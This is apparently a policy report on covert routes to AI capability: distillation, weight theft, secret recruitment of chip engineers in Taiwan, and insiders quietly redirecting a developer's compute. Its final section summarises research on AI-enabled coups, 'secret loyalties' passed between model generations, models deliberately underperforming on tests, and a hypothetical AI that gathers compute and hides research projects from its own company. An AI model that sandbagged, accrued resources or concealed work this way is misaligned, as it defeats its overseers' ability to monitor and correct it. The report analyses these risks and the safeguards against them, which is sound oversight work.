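Small experiments show that the gain from distillation can be large. In its 2025 paper on R1, DeepSeek tried two methods separately on a model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning alone brought it to 47% on a hard mathematics exam, while fine-tuning on R1's answers brought it to 73%. This was not covert, because DeepSeek owned both the method and the teacher model, R1. But R1 was about twenty times larger than the student, and a student closer to its teacher in size and ability has less to gain. Anthropic reports that distillation significantly improved models in its own research, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories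 took, but it gives no figures.

People who train models tend to describe distilled data as a starting point. Beren writes that it mostly prepares a model for reinforcement learning, which produces the larger gains. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* treats a first set of distilled answers as the beginning of a long effort, most useful when a laboratory enters a new field. An earlier essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, says that the benefits are uneven, though very large for some skills, and that much of the use is ordinary data processing. These accounts leave out that when the teacher also grades the student's reinforcement learning, some of the later gains depend on the teacher too.

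The dispute over Kimi K3 shows how far the estimates differ. The three agencies write that Moonshot used significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect as a teacher because it appeared too late. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, puts the gap between the two models at only 37 days. A laboratory could add some fine-tuning data in five weeks but could hardly build a model around it. Anthropic's September report also fits Lambert's view better, since it describes the requests Moonshot forwarded as going overwhelmingly to Opus, an older line of models.

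Sources disagree on whether a distilled model can match or overtake its teacher. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up. Microsoft AI (2026) says that distilled ability comes faster but is harder to steer and less robust, though this is a design principle for its own model, not a test result. The White House wrote in April 2026 that covertly distilled models do not match the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replies that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1. Both can be right, because a laboratory that distills also does its own research. Distillation probably explains a good part of how quickly and cheaply Chinese laboratories follow their rivals, but less of how good their best models are.

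### Stealing the weights

The best-documented leaks of model weights involve models much less valuable than the leading ones. In 2022 intruders stole the image models of the start-up NovelAI. In 2023 someone posted Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had shared it with researchers. In 2024 an employee at a customer of the French company Mistral leaked an early Mistral model. The New York Times reported that an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took details of employees' discussions, but did not reach the systems that held the models.

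This short list is weak evidence that theft is rare, because the owner of copied weights still has the originals, while the owner of stolen chips can see that they are missing. The owner of the weights can learn of the theft only from a record of the transfer, from an informant, or because the copy turns up somewhere. The NovelAI, Llama and Mistral cases became known because the files appeared in public. A state that ran a stolen model on its own machines would have good reason to keep it secret.

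The best time to catch someone stealing a model is during the copying, because the files are large. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. Copying it over a connection limited to 10 megabits per second would take more than nine days. Anthropic has used limits of this kind since 2025. They cannot stop distillation, which uses the answers the company sells. At about four characters per token, the text Lambert estimated for the first three campaigns is 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes, as much data as the weights of a large model. That text was obtained through ordinary customer accounts.

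The usual scale for weight security comes from the research organization RAND. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues described 38 ways to attack a developer and proposed five security levels, each defined by the kind of attacker a developer could probably stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 professional hackers looking for easy targets. Level 3 is meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the most capable states, and level 5 their highest-priority ones. Their recommendations include keeping fewer copies of the weights and giving fewer people access to them.

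The leading developers are hard to place on this scale in 2026. CNAS wrote in June that American companies had invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programs against insider threats, but spending does not show which attackers they could stop. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 was meant to stop criminal groups and most other attackers, but not the most sophisticated states. That aim is close to RAND's level 3. Stopping a government that assigns its best hackers to the theft would require level 5 security, and if the theft succeeded, the developer might never find out.

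## How are skilled staff recruited in secret?

A thief who steals a model's weights gets one finished model, but building the next one takes people who have done such work before and know much that they have never written down. Tom's Hardware's *China intensifies efforts to poach semiconductor talent from Taiwan* describes stealing a chip manufacturing process without stealing the factory as close to impossible. According to The Next Web's *Taiwan is investigating 17 Chinese firms for poaching its chip talent*, a veteran engineer knows details of how a production line runs that no patent contains and that rivals take years to reconstruct. Training a large AI model probably depends on similar experience, since an engineer who has kept thousands of chips working together for months has seen failures that nobody publishes.

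Recruitment becomes covert when someone hides who the employer is, where its money comes from or what the work is for. They may hide this from the engineer being recruited, the engineer's current company, or a government that has to approve the new employer. A rival that recruits openly under its own name is not recruiting covertly, even if it offers ten times the usual salary.

### Front companies in Taiwan

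The best-documented hidden employers are Chinese technology companies in Taiwan, which makes around 90% of the world's most advanced chips. Under Taiwan's Cross-Strait Act, Chinese companies need approval to open an office or do business there, including headhunting. Reuters' *Taiwan probes 11 Chinese firms for illegal poaching of tech talent* explains that Taiwan also bans Chinese investment in some parts of the chip industry, including design. A Chinese chip designer that wants a team in Hsinchu, the center of the industry, therefore has a strong reason to hide its identity.

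Prosecutors say the network-equipment maker Gongjin Electronics first applied openly to Taiwan, which rejected the application over the company's alleged ties to the Chinese military. They say Gongjin then returned through a foreign investment structure, with a Japanese citizen as its representative and operating money from China. *166 Investigations, 36 Convictions* (Edwards, 2026) retells this case and several others from an investigation by the news site Rest of World.

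A company that registers a front under a false name still has to pay its engineers and receive their work. Prosecutors say that Canaan Creative, a Beijing chip company, used a Taiwanese citizen to set up a local firm in 2017. According to Taipei Times (2025), the engineers there uploaded data directly to Canaan's servers in Beijing over virtual private networks, and Canaan paid $15.42 million in "service fees" between 2018 and 2024. That is a small expense for a chip company. If it all went on salaries, it would pay for about 18 engineers over that period at $120,000 a year each, about twice the average salary in Taiwan's industry.

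Payroll records can expose a front company, because an ordinary insurance filing shows officials who employs its engineers. Taipei Times (2026) reports that Novosense Microelectronics allegedly kept its staff off standard employee insurance and paid them in US dollars through personnel firms in Singapore and Hong Kong. Another company, ACTT, allegedly told its staff to register for health insurance through trade unions or district offices, according to a Taipei Times report on raids in August 2024.

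Bitmain, a cryptocurrency-hardware company with ties to Sophgo, was an early target of investigators. In March 2021 they searched the offices of its two Taiwanese units, WiseCore Technology and IC Link, and interviewed 19 people. Prosecutors suspected Bitmain of illegally recruiting hundreds of engineers over three years to develop AI chips. They said it created a new entity in China whose chairman, a Taiwanese engineer, hired former colleagues and formed a headhunting team. The team offered double salaries and advertised openly on Taiwanese job sites. Taipei Times cited local media reports that IC Link hired 200 engineers in 2018 alone. Because the jobs were public, Bitmain had to hide only the Chinese parent behind them, if prosecutors are right. Bitmain did not respond to requests for comment.

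The allegation against SMIC, the foundry that makes some of Huawei's AI dies, is better known but much less detailed. In March 2025 the Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry said that SMIC had set up a Taiwanese subsidiary posing as a Samoan company to hire engineers. Blanchard (2025), in *Taiwan says China's SMIC suspected of illegally luring tech workers*, notes that the bureau gave no details beyond the subsidiary's location in Hsinchu County. It did not say how many people SMIC hired or what they worked on, and SMIC did not immediately respond.

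In 2024 a court convicted two former executives at the phone maker Xiaomi of running an illegal business. Prosecutors had accused them of using the company's money to build a team of more than two dozen engineers to develop phone chips, at the direction of a Xiaomi co-founder. In November 2025 a court document revealed an arrest warrant for Pete Lau, the founder of the phone maker OnePlus, over a software unit that allegedly recruited more than 70 engineers and had operated since 2014. If that date is right, the unit ran for six years before Taiwan created a task force to look for such companies.

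Several accusations involve Chinese state money more directly than the chip-smuggling cases do. The Investigation Bureau says that HestiaPower, a power-semiconductor maker, used overseas shell companies and took money from an offshoot of China's national chip fund and from a finance-ministry fund. It also says that Tongfang, owned by the state nuclear company, set up a Taiwanese firm that recruited a research team of nearly 100. State ownership and funding make it harder to see these companies as purely private, but they do not prove that an official ordered the hiring.

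Taiwan has repeatedly raised the penalties. In 2019 it raised the maximum fine for mainland companies that invest without approval to NT$25 million, more than 40 times the old limit, according to Edwards. In 2022 it banned Chinese companies from operating without permission through local nominees or indirect shareholdings, according to Winston & Strawn's *Taiwan’s MOJ Raids 10 Chinese Tech Companies for Local Talent Poaching* (2022). It also made stealing designated critical technologies a crime of economic espionage, with up to 12 years in prison. The list of those technologies grew from 22 items in 2023 to 42 in February 2026, according to Chambers and Partners' *Corporate M and A 2026* (2026). Before the penalties increased, some Taiwanese engineers apparently reasoned that $1 million might be worth two years in prison, according to Resilience Media.

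### An engineer who was not told

In the spring of 2020, a 32-year-old chip designer in Hsinchu took a job at Blue Ocean Smart System, which called itself an American company, to work on an AI chip. The salary was $120,000, enough to send his two children to a private elementary school. After a while he noticed that he had never spoken to an American colleague. He gave his code and chip designs to the people in his weekly meetings, who were all in Nanjing.

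Investigators raided the company in August 2021. They alleged that it was a front for a Nanjing firm whose Chinese name differed from the company's by one character. The Taiwanese office closed.

The engineer liked the work and stayed. Nobody had asked him to steal anything, and having colleagues in Nanjing proved little, because a real American company could also have a team there. Vincent Huang, a Taipei lawyer who has represented more than a dozen people summoned for questioning, told Rest of World that some of them struggled to prove they had no way to check who funded their employer. When another small design firm later approached the engineer, he could find little about it and turned it down. He eventually joined an American chip company after checking it.

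Trade-secret law probably would not cover a designer who invents a new circuit for a hidden employer, because the designer can contribute years of skill without taking a document from anyone. Taiwan's Cross-Strait Act does cover the case, because the only test is whether the employer had permission to operate in Taiwan.

### Counting raids and convictions

The Investigation Bureau set up its task force in late 2020 and announces its searches in rounds.

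| Round | Chinese firms | Sites searched | People questioned | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8 | 30 | 65 | 135 |
| March 2025 | 11 | 34 | 90 | 180 |
| July–August 2025 | 16 | 70 | 120 | Hundreds |
| March 2026 | 11 | 49 | 90 | More than 185 |
| July–August 2026 | 17 | 64 | 114 | 330 |

The 17 firms in Taiwan's latest round of investigations include the equipment maker ACM Research Shanghai, the chip designers Goke Microelectronics and Actions Technology, and a battery maker, according to Reuters' *Taiwan investigates 17 Chinese firms for suspected poaching of high-tech talent*. No court has convicted any of the 17 over these allegations. Few of the firms in any round develop AI models, so the Taiwanese cases are relevant to AI mostly because they involve people who design and make chips.

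The March 2025 and March 2026 rounds each involved 11 firms and 90 people, but they were different operations, and the matching counts seem to be a coincidence. SMIC was the best-known target in 2025. In 2026, agents searched 15 more sites between March 16 and 25. *Prosecutors probe China talent poaching* (Liao, Weng and Pan, 2026) names a different set of firms, including SG Micro, Anker Innovations and Aqrose Technology.

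The running total is less reliable. In March 2025 the Investigation Bureau said it had investigated more than 100 cases since 2020, and it gave the same figure a year later. The total must have risen in that time, because the table shows 27 firms for 2025 and 28 for 2026. Those counts agree with the 25 to 30 investigations a year that one of the bureau's investigators described to AFP, a rate that would give 150 to 180 cases over six years.

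The better total is therefore 166 completed investigations into technology businesses that allegedly concealed Chinese ties. Taiwan's Investigation Bureau gave this previously unpublished count to Rest of World, which reported it in Kinling Lo's *Taiwan’s six-year hunt for China’s undercover chip labs* (2026). Rest of World also found 36 convictions in Taiwan's public database of court judgments. All were for running a business without approval, and 33 of the companies did research and development or chip design. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan cracks down on tech businesses with illegal Chinese ownership* repeats both figures, giving the second as "at least 36 convictions."

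Because a case appears in the database only after a judgment, the 22% figure (36 convictions found out of 166 investigations) is not a conviction rate. The Hsinchu prosecutors say they prosecute about 70% of their illegal-operation cases. If other offices did the same, 166 investigations would have led to about 116 prosecutions, 80 more than the convictions found. Some of those cases are presumably still in court. Others may have ended in settlements like one that Taipei Times (2024) describes, in which two men who had helped Chinese companies operate illegally admitted wrongdoing, paid NT$500,000 and NT$300,000, and received three years of deferred prosecution.

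Edwards also writes that the Investigation Bureau raided 100 companies in 2021 alone. That is hard to reconcile with Taipei Times (2022), which reported that, as of April 2022, about 100 companies were under investigation but investigators had raided or questioned only 27, and there had been seven prosecutions. Edwards's figure of 100 is probably the number of companies investigated, not raided.

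### Linwei Ding's second job

The main American prosecution over AI staff was that of Linwei Ding, who joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and secretly held a second job. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft*. The pages covered Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer.

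During the same months, Ding was in talks to become chief technology officer of Rongshu, a Chinese start-up, and began founding his own company, Zhisuan. He did not tell Google about either. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, an intern used Ding's Google identification card to make it look as if he were in the office while he was in China promoting Zhisuan. Ding was offering investors his experience as well as the files. In a November 2023 document, Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it."

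In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. The Justice Department called the espionage verdicts the first of their kind involving AI. On August 20 Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage verdicts for lack of evidence that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The trade-secret convictions stood. On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives the standard range as zero to six months. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal, and Ding is appealing the conviction.

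In the August ruling, Judge Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble," according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, but at sentencing the judge called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property." Ding also risked exposure by marketing Google's technology to investors in China. More careful people would be harder to catch, so we may learn little from this case about how a skilled recruiter and a discreet engineer would behave.

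In October 2026 the State Department imposed sanctions on the start-up incubator MiraclePlus, three firms linked to it, and Zhisuan. The department says MiraclePlus gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, and no court has ruled on the question. China's commerce ministry said the country's AI achievements have nothing to do with stolen trade secrets, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

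### Talent programs and travel limits

Chinese authorities run "talent plans" that offer money to skilled people who bring their work to China. These programs are public, and taking part is not in itself theft or espionage. Participation becomes covert when someone hides it from an employer or funding agency that has asked about it. The best-known American example is the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted in 2021 of lying to investigators about his role in China's Thousand Talents program. Prosecutors did not charge him with passing on secrets.

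In late 2023, Ding applied to a plan in Shanghai and wrote that he would help China reach an international level in computing infrastructure. The application appears to show an intent to help the state, but he submitted it months after the uploads that the jury had considered. It is therefore only indirect evidence of what he intended between May 2022 and April 2023, the period the judge asked about.

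China also appears to worry about losing its own people. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid traveling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. The Information reported soon afterward that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. Taiwan formally requires some current and former employees in core technologies to get government approval before traveling to China.

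### Hiring in the open

American AI companies recruit from one another under their own names, and on a much larger scale than most of the Taiwanese fronts. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. By comparison, John Chen, a director of the Taiwanese chip designer MicroIP, told Rest of World that Chinese offers were often five times a Taiwanese salary and later reached ten times.

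A company can also hire a start-up's team without buying the start-up. In March 2024 Microsoft hired two founders and most of the staff of Inflection, an AI developer, and reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection kept its name and remained a separate legal entity. Critics see such deals as a way around merger review. Britain's competition authority decided that this one counted as a merger, then cleared it. The dispute was over how to classify the deal, and the engineers, Inflection and the regulators all knew that Microsoft was the new employer.

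### Objections to policing recruitment

Most moves between employers are lawful, and enforcement can hurt people who have done nothing wrong. Under the first Trump administration's China Initiative, prosecutors brought a series of cases against American academics of Chinese origin, most of which failed, according to The Wire China. In 2021 they charged the MIT engineer Gang Chen with hiding ties to China, then dropped the case a year later. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022 and said it would pursue Chinese economic espionage in other ways. Such cases can also backfire, because a scientist who fears prosecution over a disclosure form has a new reason to accept an open offer from China.

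Taiwan's prosecutors avoid part of this problem because they mostly have to show that a company lacked a permit, without guessing at an engineer's loyalty. But agents questioned 479 people in the five rounds above, and some may have known as little about their employer as the Blue Ocean engineer did.

A company can break the permit law without taking anyone's secrets, so the permit cases are also weaker evidence of theft than the headlines suggest. The Hsinchu prosecutors bring charges in only about 20% of their trade-secret cases, because theft is much harder to prove than a missing permit. Beijing has called the raids politically motivated. Hui He, who leads research on China's semiconductor industry at the consultancy Omdia, told Rest of World that Chinese firms opened offices and hired abroad because they needed products and markets, just as Western and Taiwanese companies hire in China.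 That would explain why a firm wants engineers in Taiwan, but the reason to register as Samoan is the permit law.

There is very little evidence that covert hiring changed any company's technical position. Winston & Strawn cite a report that Taiwan's science parks lost about 10% of their workforce to mainland China over three years, but that figure does not separate secret recruitment from open moves. Bitmain allegedly hired Taiwanese engineers to develop AI chips, and Sophgo later ordered the dies that were found in Huawei's processors, but nobody has publicly shown that those engineers worked on the dies. Zhisuan developed software for training models, but no public evidence shows that it built the supercomputer Ding advertised.

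Experts still put China three to ten years behind TSMC, though the gap might have been wider without the hidden teams. He thinks poaching has slowed in the last three to five years, partly because rules are tighter and partly because China now has more chip engineers of its own. Many in the industry credit the most progress at a Chinese foundry to someone who was hired openly, Liang Mong-song, a former TSMC research director who became co-chief executive of SMIC in 2017. TSMC had earlier taken Liang to court over a move to Samsung, so it already knew how valuable a single engineer could be to a rival.

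## Could a developer secretly redirect its own compute?

A large AI developer already has the chips, models and skilled staff that smugglers, distillers and front companies must take from others. Its executives, a few of its employees or a government partner could use some of these for a purpose hidden from the board, colleagues, regulators or the public. There is no publicly documented case of a developer secretly training a model this way. The nearest cases are two disputes over who got a company's chips, and a fair number of insiders knew about each.

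### Who would notice?

In a large cluster, a scheduling program assigns chips to jobs and records which account submitted each job, how many chips it used and for how long. The engineers who run the cluster can normally read these records. Finance staff see the cost of the chips but not the jobs they ran, and researchers mostly see their own team's jobs and how long they have to wait for chips. Developers don't publish which staff can see this information, so outsiders depend on occasional leaks to find out.

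One such leak describes how OpenAI allocated compute in 2023 and 2024. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the company's leaders set compute budgets every quarter, and that researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity in between. The vice president of research relayed refusals, and the chief technology officer was among those who decided. At a company run like this, a hidden project would need either a false description in the budget or a few senior people willing to leave it out. An engineer checking the job records would see that somebody was using 5,000 chips, but would probably have to trust the job's stated purpose.

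Good records also help only if somebody reads them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, April 2025) cited evidence that AI companies were not monitoring how their own staff used their models.

### Tesla's chips

In December 2023, an internal Nvidia memo said Elon Musk was "redirecting 12K of shipped H100 GPUs originally slated for Tesla to X instead," according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk had Nvidia send AI chips intended for Tesla*. Musk controlled the carmaker Tesla, the social network X and the AI start-up xAI. In exchange, Tesla was to get chips that X had ordered. CNBC obtained the memo and reported on it in June 2024. It calculated that the change delayed more than $500 million worth of chips for Tesla by months, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk redirects Nvidia chips for Tesla to xAI*.

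Musk replied on X that Tesla had nowhere ready to install the chips, and that they would otherwise have sat in storage. Data Center Dynamics reported his reply and noted that Nvidia declined to comment.

The redirection was only partly covert. Nvidia's staff knew about it, and the people at X who received the chips must have known too. No public evidence shows that Musk hid it from Tesla's board. Shareholders had more reason to complain. In April 2024 Musk told them that Tesla would go from 35,000 active H100s to 85,000 by the end of the year. CNBC's *Elon Musk ordered Nvidia to ship thousands of AI chips* concludes that this exaggerated Tesla's purchases, based on emails in which Nvidia's staff wrote that Musk's comments conflicted with the company's bookings. But Musk also said that an extension of Tesla's Texas factory would house 50,000 H100s, which would bring the total to exactly 85,000.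 The figure may therefore have been a sincere plan for which Tesla had not yet ordered the chips.

Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the CNBC report in a letter to Tesla's board about Musk's conflicts of interest, and "conflict of interest" seems the right description of the case. The case is good evidence that one executive can move 12,000 chips between companies by instructing a supplier, and that shareholders may learn of it only if somebody leaks the supplier's emails.

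### The 20% promise

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years." In May 2024, it disbanded the team. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never got close to 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. The New Yorker later put the share at about 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew.

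OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote when he resigned that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, replied that they were grateful to Leike and that the company needed to keep elevating its safety work. The parts of their reply that Kahn quotes do not address the 20%. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board's failed attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, but another said the team had been short of compute from the start.

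The team knew about the shortage because OpenAI was refusing its requests, but the public didn't know for about ten months. It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise in that time, because nobody had defined what the promise meant. One source told Kahn that it could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. The New Yorker's figure fits the last reading, but disbanding the team after ten months made that reading much less believable. If the sources are right, OpenAI used compute for other work while leaving its public promise uncorrected, which is close to covert diversion from an announced purpose. Vaguer promises make such diversion easier because nobody can show when they became false.

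### What 1% could do in a month

The Superalignment team had about 25 people, so 1% or 2% of a developer's compute is what one real team reportedly had to work with. Suppose that a developer in 2026 has 500,000 H100e and somebody secretly takes 1% of it, or 5,000 H100e. At 40% of peak speed, these chips deliver

5,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

or about 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days. They would pass the lowest of the proposed treaty limits, 10^24 FLOP, on the sixth day.

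Over the month, the hidden project would use 3.6 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million to train its V3 model on H800s, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower connections. The hidden project could therefore train a model like V3, which was among the best open models at the end of 2024, if it already had the data and a working recipe. It could not train a new frontier model. The 100,000-H100 cluster described earlier would do about 60 times as much computation in its 90 days.

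But insiders have little reason to start from nothing when they can take the company's best unreleased model and change it. A common rule of thumb puts the FLOP for training at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters on each token, fine-tuning on a billion tokens takes

6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP,

which the 5,000 chips could do in five minutes. Fine-tuning on that scale could be enough to strip out a model's refusals, and a check that looked only for large training runs would miss it. The group could also simply run the model. If each H100e supports ten copies of an AI agent, which could easily be wrong by several times in either direction, 5,000 would keep 50,000 agents working around the clock.

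The diverted 1% of compute would be hard to detect from outside because it would draw only about 6.5 of 650 megawatts, and broken or idle chips probably cause bigger swings in power use. Colleagues are more likely to notice, because researchers waiting for chips care a great deal about who has them.

### Fewer people who need to know

A secret training run today needs people to prepare data, write code, fix failures and test the result. If it takes 30 people, and each has a 2% chance of telling somebody within a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%. With three people, it is about 6%. Automating the work could reduce the team from 30 people to three. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to research at leading companies.

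In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that a small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. Most of the steps in their argument are about redirection inside a company.

They assume that AI will outperform the best human experts in fields such as AI research, hacking and strategy. They acknowledge that people disagree about when this will happen, and that none of their scenarios would work with the AI of April 2025. This objection is somewhat weaker now. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a recent report that Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development significantly.

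Next, they argue that executives can steer compute to their own projects and demand access to models without monitoring. The Tesla and OpenAI cases support the claim about compute, but they give less support to the idea that executives could do it quietly, since people talked to reporters in both cases.

An engineer may refuse an order or report it, but AI systems that replace the staff could obey whoever controls them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse too, and to alert outsiders when somebody asks for help with a coup. Automated researchers may also leave fuller records than human ones, because a company can log everything they write. However, these protections depend on the people who control training and the logs, and those are the people under suspicion. Refusals would not stop an executive who has access to a version of the model without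 them.

For the argument to hold, the group must also be able to hide what its models can do. In 2025 no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally, and a model could deliberately do badly on tests. The next step in the argument is "secret loyalties," where a chief executive has AI systems build the next generation to serve the executive covertly. Each generation passes this loyalty to the next, and it perhaps eventually reaches military systems. If that worked, a short misuse of compute could matter long after the chips had returned to ordinary use.

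Inserting such a loyalty is the most speculative step before the coup itself. Forethought concedes that doing so unnoticed would currently be very difficult, and that detection methods will improve too. The plan is also dangerous for the planner, who would have dismissed the people most likely to notice that the AI had goals of its own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar accept that the AI systems might seize power for themselves after such a coup. But a reader can reject all the claims about coups and still accept the earlier steps, which are enough for an executive to deceive a board about how 1% of a computing fleet is used.

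### Progress without new chips

In a report from the evaluation company Apollo Research, Stix and colleagues worry that outsiders may not be able to see how fast a company is advancing. Outsiders have followed AI progress by watching companies build data centers and release products. If AI systems improve the software used to make their successors, a company could advance quickly without doing either.

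The report illustrates this with a calculation. Algorithms now improve by about 3 times a year, meaning that the same result takes a third of the compute. According to the report, if AI tripled this rate of progress, algorithms would improve by 9 times a year, and a year's progress at the current rate would take six months. This isn't quite right. Because the improvement compounds, 9 times a year is only double the current pace. Tripling the pace would give 3^3, or 27 times a year, and a year's progress would take four months. After a year, a hidden project's 5,000 chips could do what 45,000 could do at the start under the report's figure, or 135,000 under the corrected one.

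Stix and colleagues also consider an AI system that diverts compute itself. In their hypothetical case, a company asks a model to improve AI research and gives it more resources each time it succeeds. The model learns that getting around rules and gathering compute are useful, and eventually runs research projects that it hides from everyone at the company, including its executives.

The two reports give partly conflicting advice. Stix and colleagues want companies to limit powerful internal models to staff who need them, which makes theft and misuse harder. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want many employees to have access, so that more people can report on how the models are used. A company could largely satisfy both by restricting who can copy or retrain a model while letting most of its staff see how much compute each project uses.

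### A government as partner

A government could ask a developer for secret use of its models or chips, and it can keep the secret in ways a chief executive can't. It can classify the work, which may make it a crime for an employee with a security clearance to tell a colleague or even a director. It can also run a model in its own facilities, where the developer may not see the logs. Forethought expects heads of state and military leaders to be able to demand access on national security grounds. No government is publicly known to have secretly redirected a frontier developer's compute, but classification would make such a case unusually hard to find.

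Stix and colleagues propose giving selected government agencies confidential information about internal models. This would help against a company that deceives the government, but not if the agency receiving the information is also the hidden customer. Forethought proposes informing legislators from all major parties, which would work better in that case because some of them would have a motive to object. Forethought also suggests contracts that limit what the government may do with a model and let either side veto dangerous projects, but a state that builds its own hidden data center doesn't need the company's consent.

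### Records, laws and insiders

The simplest internal safeguard is to require several people to approve any large job and have others compare the logs with each user's assigned work. Forethought also recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a finished model, a short number calculated from its weights that changes if anybody alters them. This would expose tampering with the original, but not changes made to a copy. It is unclear whether any developer keeps records that its chief executive could not change or order staff to ignore. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar say that security has to hold against the most senior insiders, and admit that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections.

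Current law would do little to expose a secret diversion. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), companies usually have to disclose very little while they develop and use a system internally, and most duties start when they release it. Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 laws and bills and found that many define "deploy" broadly enough that it could cover internal use. Colorado's AI law, for example, defines it as using a high-risk system. Regulators would still have to adopt that reading. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But if executives kept a project out of those assessments, the summaries would omit it too.

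Employees who know about a hidden project can report it, but companies can make this expensive. Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. Departing employees had to sign agreements under which the company could take back vested shares from anyone who criticized it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, OpenAI had never enforced it, and the company was changing its paperwork.

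### Evaluators inside the building

Since October 2026, outsiders have had a closer view of Anthropic and OpenAI. On October 15 Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and internal tools. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's terms at Anthropic differ considerably from Apollo's at OpenAI.

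| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| What they may see | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see | Selected models, training data, test results, monitoring systems and flagged behavior |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | OpenAI approves contacts in advance; assessors can ask for more |
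| Publishing | No approval needed; Anthropic can remove only set categories, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable |

According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, METR can publicly disagree with a removal as long as it doesn't reveal the removed contents. Apollo can explain how removals affect its conclusions. The blogger thezvi quotes a further condition in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal. This condition matters a lot for a hidden project, because an employee's remark may be the only evidence at first.

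Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September, and critics say OpenAI's program falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mother Jones objected in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI, but the program's published terms mostly support the criticism.

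The assessors' ability to find redirected compute is limited more by what they are looking for than by their access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, while METR will focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce on its alignment tests, and Goodfire on monitoring and debugging training runs. These are sensible ways to look for a disobedient model, but an executive's secret project would use an obedient one, probably in a job far smaller than the largest run. METR has a better chance of coming across such a job at Anthropic, where its access is broader, though Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic treats details of its computing power as trade secrets and does not want them made public.

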